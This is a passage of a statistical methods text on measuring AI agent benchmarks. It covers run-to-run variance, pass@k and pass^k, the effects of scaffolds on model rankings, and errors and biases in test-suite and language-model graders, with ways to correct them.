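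An intraclass correlation can also serve as a reliability coefficient that measures how well systems can be distinguished by their runs. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the model, the time limit, the instructions and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained 54%. The reliability of one run is therefore 0.46. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.81, in line with their advice to use about five. These figures pool three tasks, so they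 don't show that a configuration that scores higher on these tasks would also do so on others.

### pass@k and pass^k

Besides pass@1, evaluators can use repeated runs to estimate *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

To estimate them from *m* runs, an analyst looks at every possible group of *k* runs. If a system passed a task in three of five runs, there are ten possible pairs. Three of the pairs contain two passes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. In general, with *c* passes and C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*:

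pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks.

More runs reduce the noise in an estimate of pass@1, whereas a larger *k* in pass@k or pass^k changes the quantity being estimated. In the example with 100 tasks, pass@1 is 50%, pass@5 is 59% and pass^5 is 41%. If the system instead passed each task half the time, pass@1 would still be 50%, but pass@5 would be 97% and pass^5 only 3%. A user therefore can't work out from pass@1 alone how often at least one of five attempts, or all five, will succeed.

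Real systems also differ a lot in this respect. Bjarnason and colleagues report the figures for the two coding models below, and the others follow from the published counts:

| System | Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 53% | 16% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 76% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens | 73% | 97% | 47% |
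| Astra | *cua-speedrun* | 87% | 88% | 84% |

Which measure to use depends on what happens after a failure. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of the skills that engineers add to agents, recommends the all-runs figure when a failure has serious consequences and describes the any-run figure as an upper bound on what retries could achieve. Retries reach that bound only if the user can recognise a successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite may be able to do so, but a customer whose refund the agent wrongly denied gets only one attempt.

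## Variance from scaffolds

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 34% and 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds on the public leaderboard it used (Liu, Liu et al., 2026, *Coding Agents Have Converged*). Among models that appear in at least two scaffolds, the median range is 15.6 percentage points, compared with a range of only 8.8 points across the leaderboard's thirty best entries.

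A scaffold can change the order of models if it favours some of them. If it helps every model about equally, the effect cancels when the models share a scaffold, so a large range across scaffolds does not by itself make a ranking unreliable.

A scaffold can also change which tasks get solved. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but only 30 tasks are solved in both. The scores are identical, but the choice of scaffold matters a lot to someone who needs one of the 40 tasks solved in only one scaffold. This task×scaffold interaction cancels when two models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold, but not when someone compares systems or generalizes a score to new tasks.

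In their pooled analysis of HAL, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that the task×scaffold interaction is larger than the task×model interaction. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it means two scaffolds with similar total scores may be good at quite different tasks.

### Inter-scaffold reliability

To measure how well a ranking of models carries over from one scaffold to another, Hardy and colleagues define *inter-scaffold reliability*. It is the expected correlation between the models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds, when both scaffolds use the same tasks:

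inter-scaffold reliability = (model + task×model ÷ tasks) ÷ (model + task×model ÷ tasks + model×scaffold + residual ÷ tasks)

The idea comes from inter-rater reliability, which measures how well two people agree when they mark the same essays. The task×model term is in the numerator because both scaffolds use the same tasks. Tasks that happen to suit model A raise its score in both scaffolds, which makes the two rankings agree more. The same term counts as error in Eρ² for a single scaffold, because that coefficient generalizes to new tasks as well as new scaffolds.

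In the invented coding benchmark from earlier, the variance components were 0.010 for model, 0.060 for model×task, 0.004 for model×scaffold and 0.100 for the residual. Leaving graders aside, the inter-scaffold reliability for 100 tasks is 0.0106 ÷ 0.0156 = 0.68.

If the effects follow a normal distribution, a reliability of ρ also gives the share of model pairs that two scaffolds put in the same order:

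share in the same order = ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

Two unrelated rankings would agree on half of the pairs. Here are the lowest and highest of HAL's nine benchmarks, with the share of pairs calculated from the formula:

| Benchmark | Inter-scaffold reliability | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.151 | 0.004 to 0.577 | 55% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.852 | 0.631 to 0.947 | 82% |

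On Online-Mind2Web, changing the scaffold reorders the models almost as much as shuffling them at random would. This estimate comes from ten models run in two scaffolds, and its interval is very wide. At the upper end, 70% of model pairs would keep the same order in both scaffolds. Still, the intervals for the two benchmarks don't overlap, which is good evidence that scaffolds matter more on Online-Mind2Web than on the other benchmark.

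### Why systems are easier to rank than models

HAL's coefficients are much higher for systems than for models, partly because scaffold differences count as signal when ranking systems. The rest of the gap comes from the error terms. For systems, Hardy and colleagues use this formula:

Eρ² = system variance ÷ (system variance + (task×model + task×scaffold + residual) ÷ tasks)

The system variance is the sum of the model, scaffold and model×scaffold components. When a benchmark ranks systems, every error term is divided by the number of tasks, so enough tasks will make the ranking of any group of systems reliable if the systems differ. When it ranks models, the error also includes the model×scaffold term, which adding tasks does not reduce.

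The high coefficients for systems assume that each system stays the same, but developers update their scaffolds. Liu and colleagues found that three submissions combining EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, a range of 23 percentage points under the same model and scaffold names. A reliable ranking of systems therefore applies only to the versions tested.

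### How much of a system's ability comes from the model

Bulut estimated how much of the variation in ability between systems comes from models, scaffolds and particular pairings. Ability here is a system's average log-odds of success, so the total leaves out task difficulty and luck on individual tasks. Bulut analysed the public results for SWE-bench Verified and for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0:

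| Data | Submissions | Models | Scaffolds | Model share | Scaffold share | Pair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 59 | 39 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 26 | 18 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

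On the full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, estimates of how much variance comes from models and how much from scaffolds are unreliable because few models were run with the same scaffolds. The scaffold share is 38% on the full leaderboard but 14% in the connected core, where models and scaffolds overlap more. The core is small, so its 95% intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for models and 2% to 39% for scaffolds.

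Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds and most submissions have five attempts per task. On the full data, the intervals for the shares are 82% to 93% for models, 4% to 14% for scaffolds and 2% to 6% for model-scaffold pairs. The shares hardly change if Bulut removes submissions that use several models or keeps only those with nearly complete sets of five attempts.

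Bulut also tested whether the pair term was necessary. If model and scaffold abilities add up, removing the term should hardly worsen the fit, and a test statistic above about 4 would be unusual. The statistic was 185 in the SWE-bench core and 181 in the Terminal-Bench core. The abilities therefore don't strictly add up on either leaderboard, but the pairings account for only 4% to 9% of the variance.

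In the simulation of incomplete leaderboards described earlier, when the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the estimated model effects correlated at 0.97 with the true ones, and predictions for pairings that had never run were off by about 5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the correlation fell to about 0.83 and the error rose to about 14 points. The real leaderboards have standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, so they are closer to the first case.

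### Do the abilities of model and scaffold add up?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that model ability and scaffold ability combine additively, which differs from the conclusion of Bulut's test. They calculated each system's ability as the sum of the two, with no interaction term, so that they could link leaderboards that share models or scaffolds but few combinations of the two.

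Their evidence is that the sum predicts results well. They hid the results of some systems whose model and scaffold both appeared in other systems, then predicted which tasks each hidden system would solve. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the sum scored 0.930. Fitting with the hidden results included gave 0.949, the best this type of statistical model could do.

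This is good evidence that the sum is useful, but it can't rule out an interaction. Predictions based only on each task's average solve rate score 0.852. Most of the score comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so a moderate error in estimating a system's ability changes the score little.

The measure is insensitive to how the two abilities are combined. Ge and colleagues hid individual results on SWE-bench Verified and tried several formulas for predicting them. The sum of the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937. A formula with a kind of interaction, which lets some models gain more than others from a good scaffold, also scored 0.939.

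Sparse data also make the sum of model and scaffold ability appear to fit better. In the analysis of all four benchmarks, 46 of 72 scaffolds appear only once. The estimated ability of such a scaffold includes any special fit with its one model, so the analysis can't detect an interaction between them.

Liu and colleagues tested for interactions between models and scaffolds by taking two models that had both run in the same two scaffolds and comparing the gap between the scaffolds for each model. EPAM's scaffold led SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the interaction was 44 tasks. Six of nine such interactions were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

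Part of an interaction like this can come from the percentage scale, on which the same gain in log-odds looks smaller for a model that already scores high. But a change of scale can't explain why one scaffold beats another with one model and loses with a different model, and Liu and colleagues found two reversals of this kind. In one of them, EPAM's scaffold was slightly ahead of the scaffold Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well behind it with GPT-4o. Combining their result with Bulut's figures gives roughly these solve rates:

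| | EPAM's scaffold | Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 38% to 39% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads in both scaffolds, by 27 points in one and about 12 in the other, but the two models score higher in different scaffolds. That reversal would matter to a company choosing a scaffold, but it doesn't change the ranking of these two models. Bulut checked how often the order of models reversed between scaffolds and found 2 cases out of 15, both with small gaps.

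The reversal in the scaffolds' ranking also depends on the version of EPAM's scaffold. The 53% is an average of EPAM's three submissions, and the lowest of them, at 40%, is behind Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. If GPT-4o was run with an early version, the apparent interaction between model and scaffold could be due to improvements in EPAM's software.

Liu and colleagues tested significance by resampling tasks, which treats each submission as fixed. Five combinations of model and scaffold have repeat submissions, and the median gap between a combination's best and worst submissions is 27 tasks. An interaction combines four scores, so if each can vary this much between submissions, the interaction has a standard error of roughly 50 tasks. The 44-task interaction would then be unremarkable, and even the two reversals, at 75.5 and 83 tasks, would not be clearly significant. This calculation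 is rough because it uses only five combinations, but it suggests that the tests show real differences between these particular submissions and are weaker evidence that the same models and scaffolds would interact in new submissions.

Bulut's pair term has the same ambiguity. When he predicted the abilities of submissions whose exact pairing was already in the data, his 95% intervals contained only 58% of the true values, so submissions with the same labels differ by more than sampling error.

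Liu and colleagues also report that adding one effect per model and one per scaffold explained 98.9% of the variance in 20 average scores, but this is weak evidence for or against additivity. The scores come from 7 models and 10 scaffolds, so the fit has 16 free parameters and would explain about 79% of the variance on average even if the scores were random numbers.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Model and scaffold effects are not exactly additive, but treating them as additive works well as an approximation. When Bulut used the separate effects to predict scores for pairings missing from the data, the predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That is accurate enough to tell a strong system from a weak one, but an error of 7 points is nearly as large as the spread of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench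 Verified.

### A complete grid on τ-bench

Leaderboards leave most combinations of model and scaffold empty. The small crossed design in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* has a result for every combination. It uses the retail part of τ-bench, and the table shows how many of the same 15 tasks each system passed in one run per task:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Average |
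|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9.7 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the Act scaffold and finishes last in ReAct, so the ranking appears to depend on the scaffold. However, a second run of Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold passed 13 tasks instead of 11, raising its score from 0.733 to 0.867. This two-task difference between runs with the same setup is half the largest effect of changing the scaffold, which was four tasks.

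The grid is complete, so the analysis of variance described earlier applies. The mean square for the model×scaffold interaction is 0.47 tasks squared. In the rerun, 2 of 15 verdicts changed, which implies a within-task variance of 0.067. Over 15 tasks, luck alone would produce a mean square of about 1.0. The observed interaction is therefore no larger than luck would produce, although a single rerun is a weak basis for estimating luck.

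The scaffold main effect is easier to see, because ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* attributes 2.9% of the variance in verdicts to scaffolds and 0.8% to models, and concludes that the measurement method matters more here than the model. That is true of absolute scores, but most of the scaffold variance comes from ReAct, which lowers every model's score and so has little effect on their ranking. On average, the other three scaffolds differ by at most one task.

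There is also some doubt about the few-shot scaffold, which gives the model worked examples. HAL excluded it after finding that the examples in the airline version overlapped with the test tasks. The grid uses the retail version, for which nobody has reported such an overlap.

### Comparing the sources on one scale

HAL seems to show that scaffolds make rankings of models unreliable, while Bulut's results seem to show that they matter little. One ratio makes the two comparable:

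model variance ÷ (model variance + pair variance)

With very many tasks, both inter-scaffold reliability and Eρ² for a single scaffold approach this value. Bulut analysed each benchmark separately, so his components include any advantage that a model or pair has on that benchmark alone. HAL's components must include these benchmark-specific advantages too for the comparison to be fair. HAL's model and benchmark×model variances add up to 0.88, and the two corresponding pair terms add up to 0.43.

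| Source | Model variance | Pair variance | Ratio | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 5.11 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 89% |
| One HAL benchmark | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 73% |

The last column uses the same formula as before. Bulut found 2 reversals in 15 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so 87% of pairs kept their order, close to the 89% that the formula predicts.

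The ratios differ by less than the published shares suggest. HAL's model share of 3% and Bulut's of 88% are shares of different totals, because only HAL's total includes task difficulty and luck. The ratios still differ, and there are three plausible reasons why.

#### Sparse overlap

Sparse overlap distorts the split between models and scaffolds on the full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard but has much less effect on the size of their interaction. The pair variance is 0.29 on the full leaderboard and 0.31 in the connected core, while the model variance rises from 1.66 to 5.11. Sparse overlap can therefore noticeably change the ratio, which is 0.85 for the full leaderboard, mainly through the model variance.

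HAL's weakness is its small number of scaffolds per benchmark, which makes the 0.67 estimate imprecise but not necessarily too low. Without the benchmark-specific terms, the Bayesian and maximum-likelihood fits both give a ratio of about 0.8, so the priors probably don't explain the gap.

#### Specialist and generalist scaffolds

HAL usually compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, such as SWE-agent for fixing code. Scaffolds on the other two leaderboards are mostly coding agents that do the same kind of work, so they may be more alike. HAL's pair variance is four times that of Terminal-Bench 2.0, as expected if contrasting scaffolds produce larger interactions.

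A specialist scaffold can produce an interaction by doing work that weaker models would get wrong. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives an extreme example from ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. On one task, seven models in this scaffold submitted identical, perfectly correct data. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. Each figure comes from only five runs, and some of the failures were in submitting the data rather than cleaning it.

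However, specialist scaffolds don't always hide differences between models. On CORE-Bench Hard, Hardy and colleagues found that models differed most clearly in the benchmark's own scaffold. The benchmark also has the highest inter-scaffold reliability in HAL, although it too combines general and specialist scaffolds.

Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold effects may stop being additive as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. So far, their data do not show that models generally do better in their own developer's scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in four other scaffolds than in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

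Testing this explanation would require running the same models in both kinds of scaffold and changing one feature at a time. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a classification of coding agents based on their source code, suggests holding the model constant and comparing scaffolds with identical tools but different control loops. Existing leaderboards can't provide this comparison, because teams choose models and scaffolds together and put different amounts of work into each combination.

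#### The spread of the models

If the models in a study differ more, the same interaction does less damage to their ranking. SWE-bench Verified has results from 2023 to 2026, with scores from 0.4% to 79%. HAL has a narrower range of models. Giving every source HAL's model variance of 0.88, but leaving its pair variance unchanged, shows how much this matters:

| Source | Actual ratio | Ratio with HAL's model variance |
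|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| One HAL benchmark | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The spread among models explains most of the gap between HAL and SWE-bench Verified, but only about a fifth of the gap between HAL and Terminal-Bench 2.0. HAL's larger interaction accounts for the rest, and the differences between its scaffolds are a plausible cause of that interaction.

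The spread of abilities also matters within a leaderboard, because most readers want to compare the best models. Ge and colleagues estimate abilities from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in log-odds. The top ten models lie between 2.1 and 3.7, with a variance of only 0.26. With Terminal-Bench's pair variance, the ratio for these ten is 0.72, and two scaffolds would put 76% of the model pairs in the same order. With the pair variance from the SWE-bench core, the ratio is 0.46 and the share is 65%. These figures are approximate because they combine estimates from different analyses. But even on leaderboards where scaffolds account for little of the overall variance, the ranking of the top ten models could change considerably with a different scaffold.

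## Variance from graders

HAL's estimates leave out graders, so they cannot show how much a score would change if a different grader marked the same runs.

### How each kind of grader errs

A test suite is usually deterministic, so it returns the same verdict whenever it grades the same work. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents in a game engine, regraded all 1,210 submissions and reproduced every verdict.

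But a deterministic grader can make the same mistake every time. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) notes that a fixed set of tests covers only some of the possible inputs, so a program that fails on the others can still pass. Tests can also reject correct work, for instance by requiring more precision than a solution that follows the instructions can reach. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders for one set of coding tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The developers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

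A state check inspects what the agent left behind, such as a file or a database record. It can reject a valid result that its designer did not foresee, and *Anchor* (2026) notes that it can accept an unintended result if the designer specified the correct state too loosely. Some graders only appear to check the state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark, grades tasks that add data by looking for an acceptance message in the transcript, even though the software can report success without saving anything.

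The simplest rules compare the agent's answer with a stored text or look for keywords, so they can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. People can recognise such answers, but they often disagree. In one dataset used in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), nine people judged which country a text favoured. Their agreement was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the average of their nine judgements had a reliability of 0.85.

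A language-model judge can also accept unexpected answers, and it costs much less than a person. Its verdicts depend on the model used, the wording of its instructions and, to a lesser extent, chance.

### Audits of automatic graders

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the language models disagreed.

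| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

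Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrongly recorded, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. In one broken task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The figures for single benchmarks are rough. For example, WorkArena's 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The graders rejected correct work in 10.7% of the audited failures. If that rate held for an agent with a recorded pass rate of 40%, correcting these errors would raise its pass rate by about 6 points. The audit covered only failures, so it didn't measure how many recorded passes were wrong.

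In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested graders on work of known quality. A grader had to accept the reference solution, reject deliberately incomplete versions of it and repeat its verdicts three times. The team confirmed defects in the graders for 57 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), 36 of 106 in the coding benchmark DeepSWE and 27 of 82 in Agents' Last Exam. These shares are not leaderboard error rates, because a defect changes a score only if an agent does something that triggers it.

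### Four components of grader variance

Suppose two judges mark the same runs and their scores differ. The difference can have four parts:

| Component | Example | Can it change the order of models? | Do more tasks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General severity | One judge marks everything lower | No, if all models share the judge | No |
| Leniency toward particular models | One judge favours its own developer's models | Yes | No |
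| Disagreement on particular tasks or answers | One judge accepts an unusual solution and the other rejects it | Yes, if it concerns one model's answer | Yes |
| Variation on repetition | A judge changes its verdict when asked again | Yes | Yes |

In the terms of the theory, general severity is the grader main effect, and leniency toward particular models is the model×grader interaction.

A deterministic checker has no variation on repetition, but it can have the other three. If its tests miss the mistakes that one model tends to make, that model gains an undeserved advantage on every regrade. *Anchor* cites earlier work in which stronger tests changed the rankings in 40.9% of cases on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The errors of the old tests therefore affected some scores more than others.

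Asking the same judge again measures only how much its scores vary between runs. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains, a judge's severity and its disagreements with other judges stay the same from one run to the next. High agreement between repeated runs therefore supports conclusions only about that judge and that prompt.

### How large the components are

Graders can differ greatly in general severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language-model judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, a Brazilian exam with a scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked essays 30 points higher than the human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower. Differences in severity made up 16.7% of the total variance.

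The usual method of choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would not have revealed this, because the correlations were similar for all the judges, between 0.47 and 0.56. In an exploratory analysis, severity also changed with the quality of the essay. If that holds for agents too, comparing a strong model with a weak one does not completely cancel the judge's severity.

The best comparison of variation between repeated scorings and variation between judges comes from *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. GPT-4o Mini scored the same outputs ten times, and then three different judges scored a set of outputs once each. On a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 between repeats and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. The standard deviation between judges was thus two to four times as large, and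 the variance about 5 to 17 times as large.

GPT-4o Mini's strictness explains part of that spread. When judging whether a source text supported an answer, it gave the lowest score of the three on 90% of the samples. It required explicit support in the text, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, which strictness alone does not explain.

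Evidence on whether graders are lenient toward particular models is mixed. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between agents built on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of the comparisons. In 18%, each judge chose the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each chose the agent from the other family. The disagreements were most one-sided on how pleasant the agent was to work with, where each judge favoured its own family in all 11 disagreements. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average.

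A judge may also score its own model's outputs highly because they are better. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference once they accounted for output quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant average self-preference after allowing the effect to differ between judges. An evaluator therefore can't assume a standard correction for self-preference and has to test the judge on the models being evaluated.

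The judge's instructions are a further source of variation. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' verdicts on whether agents called the right software tools with those of a fixed rule. Given the correct answer, Qwen3-32B agreed with the rule 4.8 to 6.5 points more often when scoring four listed criteria than when giving a free-form assessment. For a second combination of judge and agent, using the listed criteria raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones, so the better prompt for one judge may not be better for another. Changing the judge's temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points.

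The rule itself agreed with a human annotator 92.7% of the time overall, but only 82.5% of the time on whether the agent had supplied the right inputs, because it penalised harmless extra inputs. Some of the disagreement between a judge and such a rule may therefore come from the rule's mistakes.

### The variance model in *CyclicJudge*

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, estimated judge variance on two benchmarks of conversation. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions and scores from 1 to 10. MindEval has 50 simulated mental-health conversations and scores from 1 to 5. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every question several times, and the same five judged every answer. For each model, a score is the sum of these terms:

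score = panel average + scenario + generation + judge offset + residual

The panel average is what the five judges would give the model on average. A scenario is a question or conversation, and a generation is one run. The judge offset is how far a judge's scores for that model lie above or below the panel average. Across the five models, the variance components were:

| Component | MT-Bench | MindEval | Divide by |
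|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.39 to 1.53 | 0.005 to 0.034 | scenarios |
| Generation | 0 to 0.27 | 0.002 to 0.10 | scenarios × generations |
| Judge offset | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.13 to 0.52 | judges |
| Residual | 0.56 to 1.49 | 0.06 to 0.21 | scenarios × generations × judges |

(With all five judges, the offsets cancel exactly, because the panel average is defined by those judges.)

By default, each question gets one answer and the whole benchmark has one judge. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the judge offset accounts for 0.34 of the 1.61 variance of a single score, or 21%. Averaging over 80 questions reduces the other three components from 1.27 to 0.016 but leaves the judge offset at 0.34, so its share rises to 96%. This share is above 94% for all five models on both benchmarks.

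This figure describes absolute scores, so it includes the judges' general severity, which does not affect the ranking. Zhu and colleagues estimate the offsets separately for each model instead of using a separate term for the judge×model interaction, so each offset includes both the judge's general severity and its leniency toward that model.

Their table of average scores makes it possible to separate the two. General severity is the variance of the judges' averages over all five models, and the rest of the judge variance is the interaction:

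| | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge variance | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| General severity | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Judge×model | 0.21 | 0.11 |

So more than half of the judge variance cancels when models share a judge, but the rest can change their ranking. Applying the mean-square method to the same table gives an Eρ² of 0.57 on MT-Bench and 0.74 on MindEval for ranking these models with one judge, however many questions there are. With five judges, the figures are 0.87 and 0.93. These estimates are rough because they come from only five models and five judges.

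Favouritism explains only part of the interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly distinguished between models on MT-Bench, giving them all between 7.87 and 8.02, so its score of 8.02 for itself is weak evidence of favouritism, even though Claude gave it 5.99. GPT-5.2 favoured itself more clearly, ranking itself first while all four other judges placed it behind Gemini 3 Flash.

### Assigning judges in rotation

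The usual remedy is to have several judges mark every answer, which multiplies the cost. Zhu and colleagues instead let the judges take turns. Suppose judge A marks 0.6 points above the panel average, judge B marks exactly at it and judge C marks 0.6 below it. The evaluator shuffles six scenarios and assigns the judges in order:

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A | B | C | A | B | C |
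| Offset | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The offsets add up to zero, so they cancel in the average of the six judgments. Using only judge A would also take six judgments, but the score would be 0.6 too high. Drawing a judge at random for each scenario would give the right score on average, with a standard error of 0.2 from the draw. Having all three judges mark all six answers would also remove the offsets, but would take 18 judgments.

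With a seventh scenario, judge A would grade one extra scenario and the remaining error would be 0.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.09. Shuffling the scenarios matters because a benchmark may list them in a pattern that could give one judge all the hard ones. Rotation doesn't cancel a judge's disagreement about a particular answer, but such disagreements average out over scenarios like other noise.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method by drawing 5,000 samples from their data and counting how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice. With five judgments per MT-Bench question, it differed in 51% of samples with one judge, 33% with random judges, 27% when all five judges marked the same answer, and 20% with rotation. At 50 judgments per question, the rate fell to 0.2% with rotation but stayed at about 50% with a single judge. On MindEval, the top model differed in 20% of samples with one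 judge and in none with any of the methods that used several judges.

This test treats the panel's average as correct, so it can't detect an error that all five judges share. Judges do share errors. On the hard tasks in *AgentJudgeBench*, the average of six judges agreed with the fixed rule no better than the best single judge. Comparison with people is therefore a stronger check. *MiroEval* (2026), which uses language models to grade research agents, reports a Kendall's tau of 0.91 with a human ranking, which means the two rankings order about 95% of pairs the same way.

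### Variance in a whole judging pipeline

Messing varied the judge, its instructions and its temperature, using material from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Three judges classified 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe. Each judged every response under five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while instructions and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed on most responses, 94% of which were safe, and nearly all the disagreement came from a few borderline refusals. Switching to a logistic model raised the share from 44% to 87%, but judge disagreement was the largest component on both scales. By contrast, on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which is graded by answer key, differences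 between questions made up 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording 0.5%.

Messing then used the components in a D study of 360 designs. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five versions, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. Judging fewer responses with more judges could lower the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

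Messing's projections also suggest that doubling the number of responses would reduce the variance by 38.7%. That estimate may be too optimistic for comparing models. Each item in the analysis is one model's response to one prompt, so the analysis counts a judge's leniency toward that model as disagreement about particular responses. Adding prompts would average out real disagreements of that kind, but not the leniency. Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not model interactions between the judge and the model being tested.

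In a simulation based on the safety data, 95% intervals that ignored the choice of judge and instructions contained the true value only 80% of the time. Adding responses lowers that percentage further, because the interval shrinks around a score that still depends on the choice of judge.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to correct a judge's score, using a sample of runs marked by both people and the judge. Here is an invented sample of 200 runs:

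| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 90 | 10 |
| Human: fail | 20 | 80 |

The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true passes that it accepts, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of true failures that it rejects, is 80%. Suppose the judge passes 55% of another 1,000 runs. The correction is:

corrected pass rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

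This gives (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 50%. The judge accepted more failures than it rejected passes, so the score was five points too high.

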